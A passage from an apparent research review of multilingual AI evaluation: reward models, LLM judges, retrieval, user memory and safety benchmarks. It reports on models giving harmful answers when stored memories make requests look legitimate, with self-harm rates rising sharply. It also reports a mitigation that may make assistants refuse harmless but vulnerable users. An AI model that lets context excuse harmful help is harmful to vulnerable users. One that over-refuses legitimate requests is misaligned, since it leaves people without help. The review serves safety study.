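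The difference between the two reward models is within the margin of error in English but not in the multilingual comparison. Yet they score almost the same on M-RewardBench (89.2% and 89.0%), so pairwise accuracy doesn't predict very precisely which languages will benefit. MR3's labels did better on regional knowledge and most of the maths tests, so neither reward model is the better teacher on every test.

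### Explicit and implicit reward models

An explicit reward model is a language model with an added scoring layer. The layer takes the activations at the end of the answer, multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, h the activations and u the weights. The harmfulness score is the same kind of calculation, except that researchers computed its direction from averages, rather than having it learned through training as it is here.

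An implicit reward model has no added layer. It scores an answer by how much more likely the model is to write it than before training:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

In this formula, π is the trained model's probability of writing the answer, π_ref is the original model's, and β is a constant. The reward is 0.69β if training doubles the probability of an answer and zero if training leaves it unchanged. Direct preference optimisation always produces a reward model of this kind, even if nobody uses its scores.

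In July 2025, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two types. They trained both from the same language models, on the same pairs, and with the same loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The preferred answer is y⁺, the rejected one is y⁻, and σ converts the difference between their scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 higher and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower, so training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's.

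In a small experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four phrases of agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", over four phrases of disagreement. Both types learned to rank these phrases perfectly. On new phrases with the same meanings, such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones got only 2% right.

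A score so far below 50% means the implicit models had learned to rank the new phrases backwards. A model's probabilities for the next token add up to 1, so when training raises the probability of "yes", it can lower that of similar words such as "certainly". Lowering the probability of "no" can likewise raise that of "nope". An explicit model avoids this because it scores the activations, which are similar for phrases with similar meanings.

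An implicit model can evidently learn to recognise good answers without being able to write them, which counts against one rival explanation, that implicit models have a harder job because they must learn to do both. Razin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which the model has to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time in new networks, but it couldn't write a single correct route.

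### Are language shift and domain shift one problem?

The main experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained them on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat, then tested them on 200 pairs at a time. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the answers, while the prompts stayed as they were. These are the average accuracies:

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
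|---|---|---|
| General chat, as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased answers | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Answers in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Answers in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Maths (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward models did better than the implicit ones on paraphrased and translated chat, but the implicit models did better on code and one of the two maths tests, and tied on the other. This suggests that language shift and domain shift are separate problems. A developer who chose an explicit model because it handled French better could find that it does no better than guessing on some maths.

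Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models are less robust than explicit ones to changes of wording and language. The implicit models did have lower final accuracy, but translating the answers into French lowered the explicit models' accuracy more, by 9 to 11 points compared with about 3. The explicit models' lead in French is mostly left over from their lead in English. The implicit models also did slightly better in French than on English paraphrases, although a translation shares even fewer tokens with the original. This may be because French words are so unlikely in an English sentence that training on English hardly changes their probabilities, while it lowers those of English synonyms. The difference of three or four points may also be chance, since each test had only 200 pairs.

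The scores for new domains are harder to interpret than those for translation. A translated pair has the same content as the original, so a drop in accuracy is due to the change of language or to translation errors. The code pairs differ in content from the chat pairs and may be easier, which would explain why the implicit models scored 18 points higher on code than on the kind of text they had trained on. For domains, we can learn much only by comparing the two types of model on the same test.

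The researchers also trained both types on maths instead of chat. The explicit models then scored 97% on similar maths problems but 48.7% on English chat, which is no better than guessing. They scored 48.4% on the French version, so the change of language made no further difference once the subject was unfamiliar, because accuracy was already at chance. The effects of the two shifts therefore don't simply add up, and someone who tests both at once could easily blame the wrong one.

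French and Spanish are high-resource languages, so these results may overstate performance in other languages. An explicit model can score a French answer because the answer's activations resemble those of its English version. That resemblance would presumably be weaker in a language the model handles poorly, which would make the scoring layer less accurate.

### One score for every user

Reward models usually learn from comparisons pooled across many people. If 70% of them prefer a brief answer to a detailed one, the loss is lowest when the brief answer scores 0.85 higher, which is ln(0.7 / 0.3). The reward model then ranks the brief answer first for everyone, including the 30% who prefer the detailed one. RewardBench and M-RewardBench can't detect this failure, because each of their test pairs has only one answer marked as preferred.

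A developer could fit the reward model to each user, but a new user has not compared any answers, so there is no data to fit it to. One solution is to learn a few typical sets of preferences and estimate which one fits the newcomer. Suppose 30% of users like detail, the rest like brevity, and everyone picks the style they like 80% of the time. If a newcomer picks a detailed answer over a brief one, the probability that she likes detail rises from 30% to 63%, and if she does so again, it rises to 87%.

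This works only if her preferences resemble those of people in the training data. If hardly any nurses in Tanzania supplied comparisons, the group nearest to a nurse there may still be a poor match for her, and two choices won't reveal the mismatch. With a generative reward model, an operator could instead describe a user's preferences in the rubric. The benchmarks in the MR3 study cover many languages and subjects, but they don't test how well a model adapts to one person.

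### How consistent judges are across languages

The MR3 study measured win rates by having GPT-4.1-mini judge the trained model's answers against its own. If GPT-4.1-mini judges poorly in some languages, its errors may account for part of the measured gap between English and the other languages.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether five judges (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B) gave the same verdicts on the same answers in different languages. The tasks were reading comprehension, maths, translation, summaries and dialogue, with 25 languages in all. Every answer was a reference answer from the dataset, so a perfect judge would have approved them all.

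Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, and treated each language as a separate rater. They report an average of about 0.3, but their published results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

These low values partly reflect the design of the test. When nearly every verdict is "correct", chance agreement is already very high. GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the reading comprehension answers. Two sets of verdicts with that approval rate would agree 95.4% of the time by chance (0.977² + 0.023²), which leaves less than 5 points for kappa to measure. The same calculation can be reversed to recover the actual rate of agreement between two languages:

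| Judge and task | Answers approved | Kappa | Chance agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading | 97.7% | 0.14 | 95% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, reading | 92.0% | 0.37 | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 85.0% | 0.24 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 55% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3, maths | 64.3% | 0.10 | 54% | 59% |

GPT-4o's verdicts on summaries had the highest kappa in the study, but they agreed across languages less often than GPT-3.5's verdicts on reading comprehension. Llama was seriously inconsistent on maths. Its verdicts in two languages agreed only slightly more often than chance, and its kappa between English and Telugu was 0.002. A developer who used Llama to compare maths ability in English and Telugu would learn very little.

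Larger models were not reliably more consistent. On translation, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a higher kappa than the 72-billion-parameter version. Aya Expanse, despite its multilingual training, was only about as consistent as the larger Qwen2.5 on yes-or-no verdicts. Fu and Liu take this to suggest that multilingual training doesn't directly help, but Aya is less than half the size of that model and comes from a different developer. The MR3 results are a fairer test because they compare models of the same size before and after training. They show a 3.1-point gain in accuracy for the 4B model in 23 languages, but a judge can become more accurate without becoming more consistent.

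Fu and Liu also tried asking GPT-4o to explain its grades, which raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on reading comprehension but hardly changed it on translation. They recommend a majority vote among the three open models, mainly because it usually beats the least consistent of them. On yes-or-no verdicts, the vote beat the most consistent of the three in only two of the five tasks.

Because all the answers were correct, the study could not detect leniency, which would hide failures. A judge that approved every answer in Telugu would have looked flawless. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a review of research that uses these judges, cites some evidence of leniency. Hada and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 leaned towards higher scores when human graders disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts.

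### Why the type of question matters

Judges look much better in two of the 2026 safety studies. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83 between automated and human verdicts on whether an answer is safe. Aziz and colleagues report 0.787 for verdicts on whether an answer is a refusal.

These figures are not directly comparable with Fu and Liu's because they measure whether a judge agrees with people, while Fu and Liu measured whether it agrees with itself in another language. The balance of verdicts also differs. Refusals made up about a fifth of Aziz and colleagues' sample, so the agreement expected by chance was much lower than for GPT-3.5's verdicts on reading comprehension. Those verdicts agreed with each other more often than Aziz and colleagues' judge agreed with people, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14.

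The type of question still matters. A judge can often recognise a refusal from its first few words, even if it understands little of the rest. But to mark a maths answer it has to follow the working, and to grade a summary it has to understand both texts and decide how much each omission matters. GPT-4o's verdicts had 91% agreement between languages on reading comprehension, but about 80% on maths and summaries.

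Grades from 1 to 5 were less consistent than yes-or-no verdicts in 20 of Fu and Liu's 25 combinations of judge and task. Fleiss' kappa exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. The review also cites Watts and colleagues (2024), who found that judges agreed less with people on answers involving local culture, and that agreement on direct scores dropped most in Bengali and Odia.

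Automated judges can misjudge particular languages even when the safety verdict is simple. A joint test led by Singapore used more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, and its automated judges diverged from human reviewers most in Japanese and Telugu. A shortage of text might explain the result for Telugu, but not for Japanese, which is a high-resource language. When Aziz and colleagues replaced their judge with a guard model, Llama's measured refusal rate in Korean nearly doubled, although the original judge had agreed well with people overall. A study's overall kappa can therefore hide serious disagreement in one language.

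### Which languages people checked

In a large archive of language research, the review found 33 papers that used automated judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. In two more, they checked only whether the judge was consistent, and in the other eight they did not check it at all.

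When papers checked their judges against human ratings in at least one language, that language was often English. Mendonca and colleagues (2024), for example, built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers that made no such check used their judges in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. The whole collection covers only three languages from sub-Saharan Africa (Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba) and no indigenous languages of the Americas.

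Reliance on a few judges makes the missing checks more worrying. GPT models served as judges in 26 of the 33 papers, and in ten they were the only judges. Language models tend to rate their own writing more highly, and when only a few models can write a language, the same model may well produce the answers and grade them.

Native speakers also need to check whether a judge's verdicts are correct, as well as how good its explanations are. For MR3, 20 native speakers of 12 languages rated the rubrics and written reasoning from 1 to 3, and they clearly preferred MR3's reasoning to that of the original Qwen3 model. These ratings are useful evidence about the quality of the explanations, but a judge can give a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict.

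The review recommends having people grade at least a small sample in each target language and reporting the statistical uncertainty. If native speakers label 200 answers and agree with the judge on 90% of them, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a judge that fails badly in one language, provided the sample contains enough bad answers to show whether the judge is too lenient.

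## Retrieved documents and stored user memories

Some failures blamed on the model may come from the documents and stored facts that the system puts in the prompt. For example, if a guide to drug interactions exists only in English, a better model won't much help a nurse who works in another language. Researchers test this by keeping the model fixed and changing only the documents and facts, and the answers often change a great deal.

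### Finding a passage and answering from it

In retrieval, a retriever first finds the few passages that best match the question, often with a second model to re-rank them. The main model then reads those passages and writes an answer.

Either step can fail, and the final accuracy mixes the two:

accuracy = r × a₁ + (1 − r) × a₀

Overall accuracy is r·a₁ + (1 − r)·a₀, where r is the share of questions for which the retriever finds the right passage, a₁ is the model's accuracy with that passage, and a₀ is its accuracy without it. Suppose that in English r is 0.9, a₁ is 0.8 and a₀ is 0.5, which gives 77%, and that in Swahili the values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, which gives 45%. Raising r to 0.9 in Swahili would lift accuracy to 57%, so the search accounts for 12 points of the 32-point gap and the model for the other 20.

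Researchers can measure a₁ by skipping the search and giving the model a passage that contains the answer. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2025), in *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this with four small open models. One of their tests used exam questions from Global-MMLU in 42 languages, without the answer options. The passage came from Wikipedia and was in either the question's language or a different one. The prompt specified the answer language.

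### Right answers in the wrong language

An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer word for word. The researchers separately counted answers that contained the reference answer in another language. These are the results for questions in English:

| Model | No passage | English passage | Foreign passage, correct in English | Foreign passage, correct in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
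| Aya Expanse 8B | 47.9% | 70.4% | 32.7% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.5% | 65.7% | 38.8% | 15.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.4% | 69.2% | 61.1% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.1% | 73.2% | 63.4% | 2.2% |

Adding the last two columns shows that Aya found the answer to 63.5% of the questions, but it gave the answer in English only about half the time. A reader who knows only English would have done better if the system had supplied no passage.

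Across all 42 languages, Aya answered an average of 32.1% of questions correctly in the right language and a further 9.6% correctly in the wrong one. Qi and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is writing the answer in the user's language. English is an extreme case of Aya answering in the wrong language, but Aya can write English, so it must have followed the language of the passage instead of the instruction. A system could catch that fault by checking the language of each answer and asking again if it is wrong, but this wouldn't help a model that writes poor Amharic.

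Word-for-word scoring also exaggerates the harm from foreign passages. In XQuAD, another of their tests, the same passage is available in 12 languages. Aya scored 67.1% when the passage was in the user's language. When it wasn't, Aya scored 31.7%, and another 13.5% of its answers were correct but in the wrong language. The researchers read 40 of the failures, in Spanish and Chinese, and found that most were right answers in slightly different words. For example, Aya wrote "idioma" where the reference answer had "lengua", which also means "language". With a Spanish passage, it could copy the expected phrase.

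### How much the right passage helps

When the researchers restored the answer options and asked only for a letter, the models no longer had to write in a particular language. Their scores were then almost the same whether the passages were in the user's language or a foreign one. Aya averaged 54.8% with both, and Gemma scored 65.8% with passages in the user's language and 66.1% with foreign ones.

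These averages suggest that the models can use a passage in almost any language. They also hide how badly the models still do in low-resource languages, as Gemma's results show:

| Language of the question | No passage | Passage in that language | Passage in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.5% | 83.3% | 81.0% |
| Swahili | 55.2% | 57.4% | 60.1% |
| Sinhala | 35.9% | 40.6% | 49.9% |
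| Amharic | 36.1% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| Yoruba | 32.7% | 38.7% | 37.1% |

Without a passage, Gemma scored 44 points lower in Amharic than in English. With a foreign passage, it still scored 37 points lower. In Yoruba, the gap shrank only from 48 points to 44. On these figures, even a perfect retriever would leave most of the gap, which is strong evidence that the context alone does not explain it.

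However, the test may understate how much good retrieval can help. The researchers accepted any passage that contained the reference answer, and some of those passages may mention the right word without supporting the answer. Gemma 2 is also a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might make better use of the same passage.

### Searching in other languages

Often no document in the user's language contains the answer. Of the 4,136 exam questions in the study, 63% were answered by a passage in English, compared with 22% in Swahili, 16% in Amharic and 9% in Yoruba. A system that searched only Yoruba Wikipedia would fail on most of these questions however well it ranked the pages.

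Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2025), in *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Command R with Wikipedia searches in many languages rather than only the user's. The wider search raised accuracy by 6.6 to 8.4 points in low-resource languages and by 3.6 to 4.4 in high-resource ones. Translating the retrieved passages into English before giving them to the model added another 3.7 to 5.0 points in low-resource languages and 2.5 to 3.4 in high-resource ones.

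Together, these gains total 10 to 13 points in low-resource languages with no change to the model, so the context clearly matters. The size of the translation effect is less certain. The study reports an overall gain of 2.2 points for Command R, which is lower than the gain for either group of languages, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

Translating the question worked much worse than translating the retrieved passages. On MKQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o scored between 46% and 49% with translated questions and between 60% and 62% with translated passages. But the systems with translated questions searched only English Wikipedia, so the comparison also reflects the narrower search.

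The two studies differ on which problem translation solves. Ranaldi and colleagues think models struggle to extract information from passages in several languages, especially low-resource ones. The multiple-choice results suggest that models extract the information well enough but then answer in the wrong language. Translating the passages could help with either problem, and counting correct answers given in the wrong language before and after translation would show which one it solved.

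### Retrieval in unfamiliar subjects

Developers train retrievers largely on web searches, so specialist questions should be harder for them. In a 2025 study whose results fit this, Qi and colleagues ran the same retriever on MKQA, whose questions come from real Google searches, and on the Global-MMLU exam questions, which include professional law and clinical medicine. For each question, they looked at the top 30 passages in every language. At least one contained the reference answer for 88% of the MKQA questions but only 29% of the exam questions.

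The difference in subject can't explain all of this. Answers to web searches are usually names or dates, while an exam answer may be a whole phrase that no article repeats exactly. Wikipedia is also a poor source for some professional questions. A fairer test would keep the form of the answers the same and have experts judge whether each passage was useful.

Passages on the right topic that lack the answer can greatly reduce accuracy. On MKQA, counting correct answers in any language, Aya scored 41.4% with no passages and 71.1% with a single useful passage in a foreign language. Adding three unhelpful passages lowered the score to 47.0% if they were in the user's language and 47.7% if they weren't. The extra passages therefore removed about four-fifths of the benefit, and their language hardly mattered. On the multiple-choice exam the loss was only about 4 points, perhaps because the options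 help the model ignore irrelevant text.

Searching more languages finds more useful passages but can bring in more of these distractions. In *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained models to widen the search only when necessary. The model searches first in the user's language, then in all the others, and finally in English alone. During training, it answers the same question in several languages, and the reward for each answer depends on how it compares with the others.

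The reward is the share of the reference answer's three-letter sequences that appear in the model's answer. If the reference answer is "Aristotle", which contains seven such sequences, the answer "Aristoteles" matches five and scores 71%, whereas word-for-word matching would give it zero. An answer in a different script would score close to zero, which should discourage at least that kind of language switching. The researchers report that the method also works for languages absent from the training, including Bengali and Telugu, but they did not test Swahili, Amharic or Yoruba.

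### How an assistant remembers a user

Stored user memories are given to the model much as retrieved documents are, except that a language model wrote them after earlier conversations. An entry might be "User has diabetes". Some systems compare each new fact with the stored ones and then add, update or delete entries. Without that step, the nurse's old prescription could stay in the memory beside her new one.

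When a user returns, the system puts stored memories into the prompt between its general instructions and her question. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues write in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) that deployed assistants often insert all the memories as one unsorted list. Other assistants search for the few memories closest to the question.

Stored memories save the user from having to explain her situation each time, and an assistant that knows she dislikes coffee can suggest tea when she is tired. Memory can also prevent harm. If the nurse's entry names her tablets, the assistant can rule out painkillers that react badly with them. Removing the memory would therefore be a poor way to fix most of the failures below.

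### Harmless memories and harmful requests

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary memories make a model less safe. Its benchmark, PS-Bench, has ten fictional users with 272 harmless conversations about work, hobbies and plans. The assistant receives 700 harmful requests from existing safety tests and 50 new ones about private data. The system retrieves three memories with each request. In the control condition, the model receives the same prompt without any information about the user.

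A classifier labelled the answers as harmful or not, and it agreed with people on 96.3% of a sample of 160. The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer, averaged over eight categories, for five memory systems:

| Model | No memory | Mem0 | A-Mem | LDAgent | MemOS | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 27.1% | 24.5% | 28.6% | 28.1% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% | 29.7% | 28.1% | 28.7% | 28.5% |
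| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% | 20.9% | 23.0% | 23.2% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% | 22.2% | 15.3% | 18.5% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 30.9% | 26.2% | 28.7% |
| Average | 13.4% | 21.8% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.0% | 26.4% |

Memory raised the rate of harmful answers in all 25 combinations, by 4 to 22 percentage points. These models would probably have passed a safety test that included no user history, but some became two or three times as likely to give a harmful answer when they had access to that history.

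Guo and colleagues call the cause intent legitimation: a stored fact makes a harmful request look innocent. In their example, a model that has stored a user's hiking trips interprets a dangerous request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions. To test the idea, they added conversations on themes such as depression or money trouble. Harmful answers increased mainly in the categories that matched the added theme. For LDAgent with GPT-4o, the overall rate outside the privacy category barely changed, from 31.5% to 31.0%, so longer histories alone don't seem to cause the problem.

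They also looked at the activations of Qwen3-8B. Activations for harmful requests were close to those for known harmful prompts, but adding memories moved them towards those for harmless prompts, much as harmful prompts score lower on the harmfulness direction in low-resource languages. The shift fits their explanation, but adding any friendly text to a prompt might have the same effect. They didn't test the model with another user's memories, which would show whether the content has to fit the request.

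Some of the requests are also fairly mild. In one, the user asks whether to sell sex, and in another, the user says that people should eat their pets after the pets die. A warmer, more talkative answer to these is a smaller failure than practical help with suicide. But results also worsened in the serious categories. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate of harmful answers about self-harm rose from 1% without memory to between 20% and 40% with it.

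### Abstract and detailed memories

Mem0, which stores short abstract facts, had the lowest rate with four of the five models. A-Mem and MemOS, which keep detailed records of events, usually did worse. The researchers conclude that detailed memories weaken safety more, perhaps because they give the model more material to justify a request.

The averages suggest that storing abstract facts avoids only part of the damage. Moving from no memory to Mem0, which stores such facts, added 8.4 points, and moving from Mem0 to the worst system added another 4.6. The five systems also differ in how they write, link and search their memories, so the level of detail may not explain their different results. With GPT-4o, A-Mem, which stores detailed memories, was the safest of the five.

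The number of memories has a clearer effect, because the researchers varied it within the same systems. With GPT-4o-mini and MemOS, the harmful-answer rate was 26.4% with one memory, 28.7% with three and 31.9% with ten. Adding a written profile of the user's personality to the three memories raised the rate to 35.4%. A system that inserts everything it has stored about a user may well have a higher rate than these tests found.

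### The privacy exception

In the privacy category, memory often made little difference and sometimes lowered the rate of harmful answers. With Qwen3-235B, the rate fell from 12.0% without memory to 5.8% with Mem0. This is because the users' histories contained no addresses or phone numbers for the assistant to reveal.

When the researchers planted invented personal details in the conversations, A-Mem's rate rose from 7.4% to 26.8% with GPT-4o and from 18.6% to 43.8% with Qwen3-235B. LDAgent's rate with Qwen3-235B fell slightly, from 25.8% to 23.8%. The small Qwen3-8B had high rates even without the planted details, because it made up personal information.

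Some of these answers are probably not leaks. In the study's example, the user mentions her address while ordering pizza and later asks what address the assistant has on record so she can fill in a form. Stored memories are meant to help with requests like this. Answering would be a serious failure if someone else were using her account, but the model can't tell that from the question. The surrounding system should check who is asking.

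### Whether the answer depends on who asks

A description of the user can also change the quality of answers to harmless requests. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models short biographies that varied the user's English proficiency, education and country of origin. The models answered less accurately and refused more often when the biography described weaker English, less education or an origin outside the United States. These models are now old, so the size of the effect in current assistants is uncertain.

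PS-Bench offers some newer evidence, although only about harmful requests. For a harder version, the researchers had a model write 1,986 requests to fit the lives of the ten users. Averaged over three memory systems, Qwen3-235B gave these results:

| User | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Deborah, bereaved and emotionally reliant on the assistant | 15.8% | 37.1% |
| Evan, who mostly discusses daily routine | 6.6% | 13.9% |
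| Average of all ten | 11.4% | 25.4% |

The researchers suggest that emotionally dependent users face a greater risk. That is plausible, but each user has a different set of requests, and Deborah's seem harder to refuse. Without any memory, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 43.4% of her requests and 19.8% of Evan's. Comparing each user's rate with and without memory is a better guide, because the requests stay the same. With GPT-4o-mini, memory added 7 percentage points for Deborah and none for Evan, so some difference between users remains. Sending identical requests with each user's memories in turn would show how much of that difference comes from the user's history.

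### Grouping memories by subject

Hannoon and colleagues tried to solve this problem by keeping every memory and changing only the layout. A language model sorts the memories under headings such as health, employment and finance before the system puts them into the prompt. In one version the headings are fixed, and in another the sorting model can add its own, such as "family".

They tested seven models on PersistBench, which has 200 questions where memories from another part of life might intrude, 200 where the user holds a mistaken belief, and 100 where a memory should help. An automated judge graded the answers. The table gives average failure rates, with the first figure for the grouped layouts calculated from the average reduction:

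| How the model receives the memories | Unrelated memory intrudes | Helpful memory goes unused |
|---|---|---|
| One unsorted list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Fixed headings | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Headings the sorting model can add to | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar to the question | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Flexible headings reduced intrusion in every model, by 8.8 points on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved the most, from 69% to 55%. The use of helpful memories rose slightly, by about 18 of 700 answers, which could be chance, but there is no sign of a loss. Dividing each subject further into subheadings reduced intrusion by only 4.2 points on average.

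The last row is another case of retrieval in an unfamiliar domain. Selecting memories by similarity excluded most of the unrelated ones but also most of the useful ones. The memory "User has diabetes" has little in common with a question about what to cook tonight, although it should change the answer. A looser threshold would keep more useful memories but also more unrelated ones.

Grouping the memories barely reduced how often the models sided with a user's mistaken stored belief, from 96.5% of cases with the unsorted list to about 95% with the new layouts. PersistBench also supplies at most about 16 memories per question, while a real assistant may collect hundreds.

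The study did not include harmful requests. Grouping may not help much with them, because it works by steering the model away from memories on other subjects. In PS-Bench, the damage seems to come from memories on the same subject as the request, which the headings would make easier to find.

### Reminding the model not to make excuses

For harmful requests, Guo and colleagues added a check before the model answers. A language model flags any memories that might make the request seem acceptable, then writes a short reminder not to use them as a justification. The memories themselves stay in the prompt. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, whose harmful-answer rate without memory was 23.1%:

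| Memory system | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after | Memory test, before | Memory test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7% | 24.1% | 30.0 | 21.2 |

The memory test asks about earlier conversations and scores the overlap in words between the answer and a reference. MemOS and MemU kept nearly all of their usefulness, while A-Mem lost almost a third. (The study's summary gives A-Mem 24.4 after the repair, which seems to be a copying error, since its detailed results give 21.2.)

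The researchers take the improvement as a sign that intent legitimation causes most of the harm. But two of the three systems ended up safer than the model with no memory, so the reminder must do more than cancel the effect of the memories. It probably makes the model more cautious in general. Giving the same reminder to a model without memories would show how much of the improvement comes from this added caution.

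The memory test can't measure the drawbacks of extra caution. The instructions for writing the reminder call for a refusal to engage with certain things, including expressions of hopelessness and emotional collapse, and allow gentle redirection only afterwards. A lonely user who mentions feeling hopeless might therefore first get a refusal from an assistant she has come to rely on. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to send the repaired assistant harmless but sensitive requests from the same ten users, with the same memories, and count how many it declines.

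## The case that measurement produces much of the pattern

Most of the evidence so far consists of failure rates, and a sceptic can accept the numbers but doubt that they all measure the same thing. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to a Swahili prompt about stealing a car. The model may be unsafe in every language, most models may answer this prompt unsafely even in English, models may do worse on all Swahili prompts, or the translator may have garbled this one. A failure rate counts all these cases the same way, so a few odd prompts could produce most of the gap between two languages.

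Zhang and colleagues make the most detailed version of this case. They borrowed a method from exam design to estimate the four causes separately.

### Item response theory with a language term

A pupil who scores 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who scores 80% on an easy exam. Item response theory deals with this by estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. In a safety test, the test-taker is a language model, the question is a harmful prompt, and a right answer is a safe one. Zhang and colleagues add terms for language:

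P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so σ(0) is 50%.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's general safety |
| δ | How much safer this model is in this language than in English (negative if less safe) |
| β | The prompt's difficulty in English |
| γ | The difficulty that the language adds to every prompt |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this one prompt in this language |
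| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

For a prompt with α = 1 and β = 0 and a model with θ = 2 and δ = 0, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. A language effect of γ = 0.3 lowers it to σ(1.7), or 85%. If the translation of this prompt also adds a gap of τ = 2, the chance falls to σ(−0.3), or 43%.

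Now suppose a test has ten such prompts and only one has the gap. The failure rate rises by nearly 8 points, from 12% in English to 20% in the other language, and that one prompt accounts for more than half of the rise.

### Anchor prompts

The equation alone can't separate γ from τ. If every Swahili prompt is 0.3 harder than its English original, then γ = 0.3 with every τ at zero predicts the same answers as γ = 0 with every τ at 0.3. Exam designers solve this with anchors, which are questions for which they assume τ is zero. They then attribute any change in the anchors' difficulty between languages to γ.

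Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. To choose anchors, they excluded prompts that nearly every model passed or nearly every model failed, compared each remaining prompt's results in English with its results in the other languages, and kept the 40 prompts whose results changed least. The fitting procedure holds τ close to zero for those 40. It also pulls τ towards zero for the other 275, but allows a large value when the data strongly support one.

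The researchers tested this selection on simulated data in which they knew the right anchors. When half the prompts had a gap, and the gaps were as likely to make a prompt easier as harder, only 4% of the chosen anchors were bad. When half the prompts were harder and none were easier, 60% were bad, which is worse than choosing at random. When the mix of gaps was copied from the study's own estimates, 27% were bad. As the researchers acknowledge, those estimates depend on the anchors, so the last simulation can't fully validate them.

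Anchors also don't separate γ from δ. If every model is 0.3 less safe in Javanese, the equation fits equally well with γ = 0.3 or with every δ at −0.3, and the split depends on the statistical assumptions behind the fit. The method can show that one model loses more than another in Javanese, but not really whether Javanese prompts are hard or all the models are bad at the language.

### Models that are least safe in English

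The study tested 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. It ran most of them at four settings of temperature and related controls, which govern how random the answers are, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting answers, about 1.9 million in all.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. If safety were simply lower in languages with less training text, English should have been among the safest languages in every configuration. English's disadvantage was largest in the Grok family, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts, 15.4% of Javanese ones, 14.7% of Swahili ones and 12.3% of Bengali ones. In Grok's non-reasoning versions, the rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. GPT models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili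 or Javanese.

This reverses an earlier result from the same prompts. According to *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), the original MultiJail study found harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The models had changed between the two results, so the low-resource gap can't be a fixed property of the languages or of the test.

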